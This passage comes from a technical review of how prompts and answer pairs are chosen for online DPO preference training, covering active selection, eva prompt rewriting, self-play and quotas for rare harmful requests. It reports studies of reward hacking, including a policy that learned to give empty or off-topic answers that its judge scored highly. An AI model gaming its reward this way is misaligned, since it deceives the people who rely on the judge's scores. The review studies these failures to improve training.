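The studies probably disagree about margins because they started from different models. A model with no preference training is often wrong when it is confident, so labels for large-margin pairs correct many mistakes. After some preference training, its confident rankings are more often right. In Yang and colleagues' data, the model ranked 61% to 63% of large-margin pairs correctly, compared with 54% to 55% of small-margin pairs. Lin and colleagues saw the change within a single experiment. When they applied Muldrew and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B, it did well in the first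 round and then fell below random selection. A rule that works in the first round may therefore be wrong for later rounds.

### Choosing prompts in more recent work

*ActiveDPO*, Lin and colleagues' own method, chooses prompts and pairs together. In each round, they drew 1,000 random prompts, sampled three answers to each, and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling. They tested it on models of 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using one dataset of Reddit summaries and one of long answers to questions. Models trained on the selected pairs generally got higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so part of the gain could be reward hacking. The grading also covered only 100 prompts per task.

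Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to differ less on noisy data and larger models. On Reddit summaries, the advantage on Llama-2-7B had mostly disappeared by the last round. They defend the extra computation by arguing that human labels usually cost far more.

They also showed that the best data depends on the model. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different SFT data, then trained each copy on the same three preference datasets. One dataset gave one copy its best win rate and the other copy its worst. Informative prompts chosen for one model may therefore be a poor choice for another, which supports scoring candidates with the current policy.

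ActiveDPO generates 60 answers for every label it requests. DOTA, a method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, avoids most of this work by choosing prompts before generating answers:

1. Generate preference pairs for a random 3% of the prompts. Use them to train an embedding model that places prompts close together if they lead to similar pairs.
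2. Divide the whole pool into clusters, such as 125 for a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.
3. Take the cluster with the highest score, sample some of its prompts, and generate and judge answers to them.
4. Update the cluster's score. It rises when the policy finds rejected answers more likely than preferred ones, and includes a bonus for clusters that the method has rarely visited.
5. Repeat until 30% of the pool has new pairs, run DPO, and start the next round.

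Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of online DPO, with a reward model as the judge. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each averaged over three runs.

| Model | Random 30% | DOTA 30% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.3 | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.9 | 45.6 | 45.8 |

DOTA performed as well as training on the full pool with about 30% of the computation, only slightly more than random selection used. It also beat random selection by about four points on open-ended questions. This is the strongest published result for choosing prompts in online DPO.

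The experiments suggest that spreading prompts across clusters was not enough. On Llama-3-8B, sampling equally from every cluster gave 39.7, barely above random selection. Always taking the highest-scoring cluster gave 40.9, so the method needed both the focus on mistakes and the bonus for neglected clusters. Selecting by entropy gave 41.2. This beat random selection, unlike in Muldrew and colleagues' results, but took 37% more computation than DOTA.

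It is uncertain why DOTA works. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high value of its score, $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, means a large gradient, but the size of the score does not determine the size of its gradient. The score also sums log-probabilities over whole answers, so it tends to be high when the preferred answer is the longer one, and selection could teach the model to write longer answers. One control experiment is also unreliable. The reported scores and costs for clustering without the first step match those for random selection on all three models, up to rounding, although another experiment shows a clear difference between the two on open-ended questions.

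A simpler way to choose prompts is to keep those whose answers differ clearly in quality. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers per prompt and used a reward model to predict the winner of every pair. They kept the prompts with the most decisive predictions, which is nearly the opposite of looking for near-ties. They then ran a single round of DPO on the model's own answers. Across two models and two datasets, training on the top half of the prompts beat training on a random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

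Under their theory, a prompt gives a small DPO gradient if the policy's implicit preferences vary little. But DPO's first update is not zero, even though those preferences do not vary at all while the policy equals the reference, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

In another experiment, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts using stored labels gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. The study describes the labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them. It also has no comparison with a random 10%, which might have done just as well, since the full-data model stopped improving before the end of training.

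All of these methods risk filling a batch with similar prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* addresses this for reward models by selecting for uncertainty and also favoring prompts from sparsely covered parts of the pool. Adding the second criterion cut the number of labels needed by 33% to 68%. The next section covers eva, a method that was also tested on selecting prompts without writing new ones.

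### Choosing only the answer pairs

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which kept the prompts fixed and selected which answers to compare. The study collected answers from 30 models to each of about 60,000 prompts. For every prompt, an ensemble of reward heads estimated the quality of the answers, and a selection rule picked two for a language model to judge. The study used each resulting dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

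The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages the gains on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

| How the pair was chosen | Answers judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
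| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Actual best and worst | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen3 model and small one | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pure uncertainty seeking was clearly worse than random selection for DPO. It looked slightly better for training a reward model, but the 1.9-point difference falls just short of the two points that Melikidze and colleagues consider significant. The most informative comparisons for estimating rewards were therefore not the most useful for training the policy. Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns more from two responses that differ clearly in quality than from two of similar quality.

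DRTS and DeltaUCB look for such differences. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs or 60,000 pairs from the original UltraFeedback dataset. The claim that the method needs as little as one-sixth of the labels is based on this result.

The saving depends on having answers from models of very different strength. Simply preferring the answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model did slightly better with DPO and needed no labels, though it did worse with other training methods and for reward models. In online DPO, all the answers come from one policy, so they usually differ less in quality. The method also generates about 1.8 million answers for 60,000 labels. Melikidze and colleagues leave prompt selection to future work, so their results are not evidence that choosing prompts saves labels.

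### A direct test in online DPO

Oh and colleagues tested prompt selection in online DPO across a wider range of conditions, using Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model with SFT, then with online DPO for 625 steps on 10,000 prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness or general instructions. Not every model and judge appeared in every setting, but each of the 27 comparisons used three random seeds.

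The targeted method, from Muldrew and colleagues, selected by entropy and then by margin, while the baseline chose pairs at random. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and relatively weak reward model, through the stronger Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver reward models, to three versions of GPT-5.

Oh and colleagues measured the win rate against the SFT model, according to the same judge that guided training, and the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows some of the results.

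| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, targeted | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 61% | 62% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
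| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. Of the ten that favoured targeted selection, six involved a large loss of accuracy under at least one method. In the other four, targeted selection led by two points or less. With GPT-5 models as judges, random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B with targeted selection won only 49% to 52% of the time against its starting point, so training had barely improved it.

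Targeted selection took 181 seconds per cycle, about twenty times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-pretrained model's answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to teach it what it needs. They did not test this explanation separately.

Targeted selection helped most clearly on harmlessness with Gemma-2B, where it avoided large losses of accuracy. With the Beaver judge, random selection lost an average of 9.6 points across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 15.9. These figures are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and the other two losing almost nothing. The pattern was similar with the DeBERTa judge, where random selection lost 12.4 points on average and targeted selection lost 0.4.

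It is less clear that targeted selection prevents such failures in general. Across all 27 comparisons, average losses of more than nine points occurred six times with random selection and three times with targeted selection. On general instructions, each method had three such losses. If each case reflects one failed run, random selection failed in six of 81 runs and targeted selection in three of 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

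### When the win rate rises and ability falls

Some of the models with high win rates had become much worse. Oh and colleagues read 16 answers at several points in one Gemma-2B training run that used the Beaver judge. The answers averaged 206 characters at the start and 97 after 100 steps. By step 300, 15 of the 16 were empty, and from step 500 all of them were. Meanwhile, the win rate rose from 50% to over 70%. An empty answer can't contain anything harmful, which may be why a safety-focused judge preferred it.

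Llama-3.2-3B failed differently with the DeBERTa judge. It wrote fluent text unrelated to the prompt, such as a remark about an election in reply to a question about naphthalene. This is reward hacking, and the win rate can't reveal it when it comes from the same judge the policy has learned to exploit.

Comparing selection methods by win rate alone can also hide differences in accuracy. On harmlessness with DeBERTa and Qwen3-1.7B, random selection had a slightly higher win rate but lost more than twice as much accuracy as targeted selection. With GPT-5-mini, random selection had higher win rates for all three models, but targeted selection kept slightly more accuracy.

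Accuracy also fell sharply in some runs with a stronger judge, Skywork, on general instructions. This happened under random selection for all three models and under targeted selection for two of them. Average win rates in this setting were mostly near or below 60%, so they gave some warning of the drop in accuracy.

A team can catch the most obvious failures by tracking answer length, counting empty answers and reading a sample every round. Benchmarks also help, but these mostly compare the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options, so a model may keep much of its score after it stops writing useful answers. A second judge should therefore also assess the text.

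### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Suppose targeted selection reaches the same quality with a fraction $s$ fewer labels. Let $c$ be the cost of a label, and $g$ the cost of the extra generation and scoring for each label requested. Targeting saves money only if

$$\frac{c}{g}>\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

If targeting saves a third of the labels, it saves money only when the cost of a label, $c$, is more than twice the cost of the extra computation, $g$. If it saves a tenth, $c$ must be more than nine times $g$. With a reward model as the judge, $c$ is close to zero, so targeting can save money only if $g$ is also very small, as it is for DOTA.

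If a GPU-hour costs $3, the extra 172 seconds per cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiments would cost 14 cents, probably less than one label from a specialist. The more serious objection is that the method did not improve the models.

The savings from selection also depend on the pool. If a fraction $f$ of the prompts are useful and the rest are useless, even perfect selection can save at most $1-f$ of the labels. This limit is 20% when 80% of the prompts are useful, and 95% when only 5% are. Targeting therefore helps most in an uneven pool, where the policy has already learned most of the material. It helps little if the pool is uniformly useful or the team can afford to label all of it.

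A weak starting model is another reason to consider targeting. Muldrew and colleagues' gains came from very small models with little training, and Gemma-2B benefited most clearly in Oh and colleagues' tests. A stronger model may need only a modest change in behaviour, which it can learn from almost any reasonable sample of prompts. This is not always true, since in DOTA's results on Llama-3-8B, a random 30% of the pool left a three-point gap for better selection to close.

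Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters and on two ordinary datasets. The choice of method matters especially because it selected pairs with large margins, which Yang and colleagues had already found to be worse than random pairs on an 8-billion-parameter model. The negative result may therefore reflect a weakness of that rule more than of targeting uncertainty in general.

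Selection also had little opportunity to help in this test, because each run would have used about 10,000 labels (625 steps of 64 pairs, with four updates per pair), as many as there were prompts in the pool. Muldrew and colleagues labelled at most 768 pairs from pools of more than 20,000 prompts. Oh and colleagues compared the models at the end of training, so a method that learned faster at first and then lost its lead would show no advantage.

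However, the positive studies also used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none of the DPO experiments collected new human labels. The economic case for targeting is strongest when specialists must label a small share of a large, uneven pool, but nobody appears to have tested it there. Until someone does, random selection is the sensible default for online DPO with an automatic judge. A team paying for human labels would benefit from keeping a random comparison group of the same size to check whether the selected prompts are worth the extra work.

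## Having a model write the new prompts

Selection cannot add kinds of requests that the prompt pool lacks, and a fixed pool eventually runs out of prompts the policy can still learn from. A developer can instead have a language model write new prompts. The best-documented method for this in preference training is eva, from Google DeepMind, which Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*. Eva keeps the usual cycle of sampling, judging and updating, but rewrites the prompts between rounds.

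### How eva works

The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model with 9 billion parameters, as the policy and ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, as the judge. The policy first went through one round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each eva round then had five steps:

1. Sample six answers to each prompt, score them, and calculate the gap between the highest and lowest rewards.
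2. Draw a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their gaps.
3. Have a language model rewrite each of these four times in succession. Some rewrites add a constraint or a reasoning step, and others move to a new topic.
4. Build a new set of 10,000 prompts, 80% of them rewritten and 20% original.
5. Sample six answers to each prompt in the new set, pair the best with the worst, and train with DPO.

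The rewrites can end up far from the original. In one published example, four rewrites turned a request for C# code to manage database-style transactions into a request for a flowchart and Java code to manage cloud services.

Ye and colleagues present eva as self-improvement, but their software settings list both Gemma-2-9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for rewriting prompts. If Gemini wrote the prompts, some of the improvement came from a much stronger model.

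### The idea of regret

The reward gap stands in for regret, the reward that the policy loses by not being optimal:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

In theory, a prompt writer maximizes the policy's regret while the policy minimizes it. If both fully succeed, the policy's worst-case regret is as small as possible. A writer that minimized the policy's reward instead would favour impossible tasks. Maximizing regret avoids this because even the optimal policy fails at an impossible task, so the regret is zero.

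Nobody knows the optimal policy, so eva estimates regret using the best sampled answer instead. This works only if the policy sometimes answers well. If all six sampled answers earn a reward of 2 when 5 was achievable, the true regret is 3 but eva's estimate is zero. The worst-case guarantee also does not apply to eva, because the model that writes its prompts is fixed and follows fixed instructions rather than being trained to maximize regret.

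### Rewritten prompts against the alternatives

The table shows the policy's results after one more round of DPO with different prompts. Only the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

| Prompts in the additional round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No additional round | 51.6 | 55.01 |
| New human prompts | 59.8 | 55.74 |
| Largest gaps, not rewritten | 56.1 | 54.11 |
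| Sampled by gap, not rewritten | 55.3 | 54.22 |
| Rewritten, sampled uniformly | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Rewritten, sampled by reward variance | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Rewritten, favouring small gaps | 52.3 | 53.84 |
| Rewritten, sampled by gap (eva) | 60.1 | 55.35 |

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 60% has a standard error of about two points. With DPO, the rewritten prompts were therefore only as good as new human ones. With three other training methods, they beat new human prompts by 1.2 to 6.1 points on Arena-Hard. The advantage over uniform rewriting could be due to chance. The most convincing difference is the 7.8 points between favouring large gaps and favouring small ones, which suggests that prompts whose answers all score alike are poor ones to rewrite.

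The low result for reward variance is hard to explain, so it is only weak evidence against using variance. Ye and colleagues report that variance correlates only weakly with the gap. But for any six rewards, the standard deviation is between 0.29 and 0.5 times the gap, so variance and the gap must rank prompts similarly unless most gaps are about the same size. If they are, sampling by gap would differ little from sampling uniformly. Variance does give more weight to the widest gaps, but that doesn't obviously explain the low result either, because rewriting only the prompts with the widest gaps scored 59.5.

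Longer answers may explain part of eva's gain. Average length on Arena-Hard grew by 13% in the eva round. On AlpacaEval, the ordinary win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, while the length-controlled rate hardly moved. Across 16 versions of the model in Ye and colleagues' multi-round experiments, the correlation between answer length and Arena-Hard score is 0.93. Longer answers can be better ones, but Arena-Hard alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

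### More rounds and the online version

The next table follows Arena-Hard scores over several rounds. In the eva rows, the first round used human prompts.

| Prompts per round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, human | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | – |
| 10,000, eva | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000, human | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | – |
| 20,000, eva | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
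| 60,000, eva | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | – |

Eva added 8.5, 1.9 and 0.2 points in successive rounds of 10,000 prompts. After a first round on about 60,000 human prompts, the first eva round added only 0.7 points, so much of the initial 8.5-point gain seems to be what any fresh prompts would have provided. The decline with 20,000 human prompts per round is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues suspect that the model had become less able to learn, but human prompts worked well in the smaller rounds, so unstable training settings could also be the cause.

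Rewriting between rounds also means that the gaps come from an older policy. An online version of eva avoids this by rewriting after every batch of eight prompts, and scores each prompt by its best reward minus its average. It works in three phases:

1. Train on human prompts. After each batch, write four variants of each of the four highest-scoring prompts, and store them in a buffer that holds 3,200.
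2. Once the buffer is full, take half of each batch from it, favouring high scores, and half from the human prompts. New variants replace those already used and the oldest ones.
3. When the human prompts run out, train only on the buffer and keep rewriting.

Combined with fully online DPO, this version scored 55.0 on Arena-Hard after 10,000 training prompts, 60.4 after 20,000 and 61.7 after 30,000. Ordinary training on 10,000 human prompts scored 52.1. Length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 55.2% to 59.1%, so longer answers are unlikely to explain the whole gain. With these settings, the 10,000 human prompts run out before the 20,000 mark, and the last third of training uses only model-written text.

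With RLOO, another online method, eva reached 62.4 after 30,000 prompts, while ordinary training reached 62.7 after 60,000 human prompts. Without a run on 30,000 human prompts, it is unclear whether each rewritten prompt improves the model more than a human one does, or whether scores level off at about the same point with both kinds.

### Drift towards mathematics and code

The share of mathematics and coding prompts grew as eva continued. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the original prompts 2.9 out of 5 for difficulty on average, and the prompts after three rounds 4.0. Ye and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum, and the model improved on the coding, mathematics and reasoning questions of a chat benchmark. But its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 24.6% before preference training and 24.3% after an eva round.

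Repeated selection makes this kind of drift likely. Suppose a category makes up a share $s$ of the prompts, and its average gap is $g$ times that of the others. If rewriting preserves the category, each round of sampling by gap multiplies its odds by $g$:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=g\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A category that starts at 20% of the prompts and has twice the average gap of the rest would grow to 33%, 50% and 67% over three rounds. If a fifth of each new set came from the original pool, the category would grow to 31%, 42% and 51%, and eventually level off near 70%. Categories with small gaps would shrink in the same way, which could nearly eliminate rare harmful requests.

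A simple remedy is to fix each category's share of the prompts and sample by gap only within categories. Sampling would still favour informative prompts, but the gaps would not determine how much the model trains on each category. Ye and colleagues did not test this.

### When the judge's mistakes choose the next prompts

The judge's errors can widen the reward gap as much as real differences in quality do. If six answers are equally good but the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the prompt gets an average gap of 2.5. In an ordinary round, this prompt contributes one bad pair, but eva is also more likely to generate several variants of it, on which the judge is just as unreliable.

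The drift towards mathematics and code makes this more concerning, because a wrong solution can look convincing. ArmoRM, the judge, identified the better answer in 97% of mathematics and coding pairs on *RewardBench* (2024), but that test may be too easy. Eurus-RM-7B, another reward model, was right on 89% to 95% of *RewardBench*'s coding pairs, yet scored only 57% for code on *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests for subtle errors and sensitivity to style. On *RM-Bench*, where guessing gives 50%, ten reward models from that period scored 50% to 59% for code and 55% to 71% for mathematics.

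Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten prompts may fall outside what a fixed reward model can judge, and recommend training the reward model further as the prompts change. Replacing ArmoRM with a larger, 27-billion-parameter model made little difference, raising the Arena-Hard score from 60.1 to 60.3 and the AlpacaEval score from 55.4 to 56.1. Their conference slides, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (2025), list signals of a prompt's usefulness other than reward as an open question.

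### Adding a constraint instead of rewriting

*LLM-as-a-Tutor* tests eva independently, although with GRPO instead of DPO. The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model adapted the prompts and graded the answers against a rubric. Training made three passes over 4,000 WildChat prompts. The average score on tests of detailed instruction following was 49.1 before training, 50.5 with fixed prompts, 50.2 when every prompt was rewritten once in advance, and 51.0 with eva. Eva's half-point lead over fixed prompts is about the size of its standard error.

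The paper's own method scored 52.0. It compares two of the policy's answers and, if they seem equally good, adds one requirement to the prompt and a matching criterion to the rubric. Eva starts from prompts that already produce a wide gap between answers, whereas this method tries to create a gap where none exists. It keeps the original request, which limits drift. Over three passes, it added an average of 0.83 requirements per prompt. Adding requirements to randomly chosen prompts, or to every prompt, gave worse results.

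Even a small addition can spoil a request. In one example, the user wants a friendly email reminding an employee about doctor's notes, and the tutor adds that the email must name the company's policy. The user never supplied the name, so the answer that got full marks contained the placeholder "[Company Policy Name]". Judges rated over 96% of the additions as preserving the user's intent, but when an addition doesn't, an answer that only appears to comply can be rewarded.

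### Starting without any prompts

In self-play, a model writes the questions as well as the answers, with no prompt pool at all. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, used one 3-billion-parameter Llama model for both roles. As the answerer, it learns to raise the score from a reward model. As the question writer, it gets the negative of the average score over $G$ answers:

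$$R_{\text{writer}}(x)=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r(x,y_j).$$

Unlike regret, this objective rewards impossible questions. In the published examples, the prompt-writing model generated requests for a comparison of teaching methods at 500 steps, a submarine that runs on a scuba tank at 1,000, and a new programming language in under 1,000 characters at 1,500. Some runs degenerated into nonsense. With a DeBERTa reward model, the answerer learned to reply to most requests in Python.

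Kuba and colleagues reduced these problems by having the original model rate each exchange for the clarity of the request and the usefulness of the answer, and adding that rating to both rewards. After self-play alone, the model won 40.6% of comparisons against the original on AlpacaEval, nearly the same as the 40.9% after reinforcement learning on an existing dataset. Adding self-play after that reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 43.1%. However, self-play did worse on a subset of typical chatbot queries, probably because the generated requests were unusually orderly.

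Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dispensed with the reward model too. A proposer writes a question $x$ and a hint $h$, and the policy answers once with the hint and once without. DPO then treats the answer with the hint as the better one. The proposer earns more when the hint makes the unaided answer $y$, which has $T$ tokens, less likely:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})\Big].$$

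A high value does not show that the hint helps. For example, the hint "Answer in French" would make an English answer far less likely without making the response better. The method removes some of these cases by training only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$. After two rounds, average benchmark scores had risen from 34.0 to 35.4 for a Qwen3 model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model.

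G-Zero also offers some evidence that instructions can limit drift. Huang and colleagues told the proposer to limit mathematics to about one request in six. In the first round's training data, 10% of the prompts were mathematics, 9% were code, and 30% were requests for advice.

### Whether the gains last

Most self-play methods improve for only a few rounds. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that G-Zero and R-Zero, which takes the majority answer as correct, both peaked after two rounds. Their own method, which also trains the judge, was still improving after ten. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's chat score from 9.6 to 20.8 and its score on tasks with checkable answers from 44.9 to 54.4. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, at 16.4 for chat and 52.7 for checkable tasks.

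Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs ranked by two assumptions, that the trained answerer beats the question writer and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks beats one written in a single attempt. When Claude Opus 4.8 checked these assumptions, it preferred the answerer in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, and did not prefer it more than half the time until the fourth. The judge therefore learned from many wrong labels early on, yet the method still worked. Each round had only 15 updates of the answerer, so ten rounds total 150, which is a short run for preference training.

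One reason for decline is that fewer of the questions make sense. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) reports that, among 200 mathematics questions checked from each of five rounds of R-Zero, the share of valid ones fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero keeps questions on which the model's answers partly agree, which it takes as a sign of medium difficulty. But ill-posed questions also produce disagreement, so the filter lets them through as if they were hard. In the fifth round, only 28% of the questions it kept were valid. In a set of 1,273 questions, repairing the 507 invalid ones raised the final average on seven mathematics tests from 46.5 to 49.9.

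A model can also repeat itself without being penalized. Many methods penalize questions that share wording with others in the same batch, but *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that the model can still return to questions from earlier rounds or test the same skill in different words. It also matters when the questions are written. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), arithmetic problems written one at a time during training were more varied than 6,400 written beforehand, and led to better learning.

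The policy's answers can lose variety too, which leaves fewer differences for a judge to compare. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found this in self-play on coding tasks, and freezing the model that writes the questions slowed the decline in variety. In preference training, a team could keep the prompt-writing model fixed, as eva does, and check a sample of its prompts each round for validity and for overlap with prompts from all earlier rounds.

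## Including enough rare harmful requests

A model can do serious damage by helping one person make a dangerous chemical, but few training prompts ask for anything of the kind. If a kind of request makes up a fraction $p$ of all prompts, the chance that $N$ random prompts include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

If a type of request makes up 1 in 100,000 prompts, a random batch of 20,000 has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. Drawing five new batches raises the chance to 63%, while using the same batch five times leaves it at 18%. Reaching 95% takes about 300,000 prompts, or 15 new batches.

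New batches help only if the pool contains the request. If the 60,000 prompts that Dong and colleagues used were a random sample of real requests, there would be a 45% chance that the pool included a request of this kind.

### What a quota changes

Suppose a developer lists 20 categories of harm, each making up 1 in 100,000 prompts. The table compares random sampling with a quota that reserves 50 places in every batch for each category.

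| | One random batch | Five random batches | One batch with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered, on average | 3.6 | 12.6 | 20 |
| Prompts per category, on average | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| Harmful share of all prompts | 0.02% | 0.02% | 5% |

Random sampling would need about 600,000 prompts for a 95% chance of covering all 20 categories, and 5 million to supply an average of 50 prompts for each. The quota does this in every round, but it makes harmful requests 250 times as common as in real use. A team that finds this excessive can give the quota prompts less weight in the loss.

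Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) provide some evidence in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that coverage matters. They removed the built-in refusals from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on a fixed set of stored answers. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. The models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the better-covered ones. The experiment did not vary how many prompts each category had, so some of this difference may arise because the poorly covered categories are harder.

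Kumar and colleagues then reduced both rates without adding any prompts. They trained in three stages, from pairs that were easy for the model to pairs that were hard, and updated the reference policy between stages. Harmful answers fell to 7.5% in the poorly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. A single-stage version with a fixed reference achieved 9.7 points of the 13.6-point average improvement across three benchmarks, so updating the reference was not the main cause.

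Better training can therefore make up for some lack of coverage. But malware and cyberattacks, one of the poorly covered categories, still made up 2.1% of the training prompts, which is 2,100 times as common as 1 in 100,000. The result may not extend to categories with almost no examples.

Quotas by subject can also leave gaps in language and format. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than in single English prompts. Either the language or the length of the conversation could be responsible, since both differed. Covering 20 categories in ten languages, with both short and long conversations, requires 400 combinations, and 50 prompts for each would fill the batch of 20,000. Including five new prompts per combination in each round would use 10% of the batch and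 give each combination 50 prompts over ten rounds. This would still leave out tasks with tools, where safety training on chat may not carry over.

### Why one example is rarely enough

A single update usually changes the policy very little. In the invented example from the first section, one update raises the policy's refusal rate on a harmful request from 50% to 53%.

The prompt may also fail to produce a useful pair. If the policy complies with a harmful request 95% of the time, a sample of eight answers will include at least one refusal only 34% of the time. Otherwise, all eight comply, and pairing the best with the worst trains the policy to favor one harmful answer over another. Of 50 such prompts, only about 17 would produce a refusal for the judge to choose.

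Stored pairs have similar problems. Kumar and colleagues checked PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, with GPT-4o-mini, which classified 82.2% of the preferred answers as unsafe. The preferred answer in that dataset is the safer of two, and often both are harmful. A quota therefore needs to cover pairs in which a safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one, as well as prompts.

Once a policy refuses almost every time, its remaining failures rarely appear in training. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.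 If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, eight samples will include one just 0.08% of the time, so online DPO will almost never have that failure to correct.

Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model complies with a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, with no attempt to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to the original and a 45% chance of giving one to the worst rewording. Each category therefore needs many different requests and several wordings of each.

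### Why difficulty and uncertainty scores can miss harmful requests

Suppose the policy complies confidently with a harmful request. Its eight answers are similar, and a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness scores them all highly. The selection rules from earlier sections would treat this prompt as follows.

| Selection rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean reward | Drops the prompt, because the rewards are high |
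| Largest reward gap | Drops it, because the rewards are similar |
| Highest entropy | Drops it, because the answers are similar |
| Most disagreement among reward heads | Drops it if all the heads learned to favour compliance |
| Smallest margin | May keep it, but the label compares two harmful answers |
| Highest mean reward | Keeps it, and training favours the most helpful harmful answer |

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, because they had learned to prefer answers that comply. Training on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons largely solved the problem.

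Even expert preferences may contain little information about safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of medical answers and rated each answer for safety. Of about 5,200 pairs, the preferred answer was less safe in 4% and equally safe in about 42%. When the answers were equally safe, the clinicians must have chosen for other reasons, and a reward model trained on such labels will learn a lot about those reasons.

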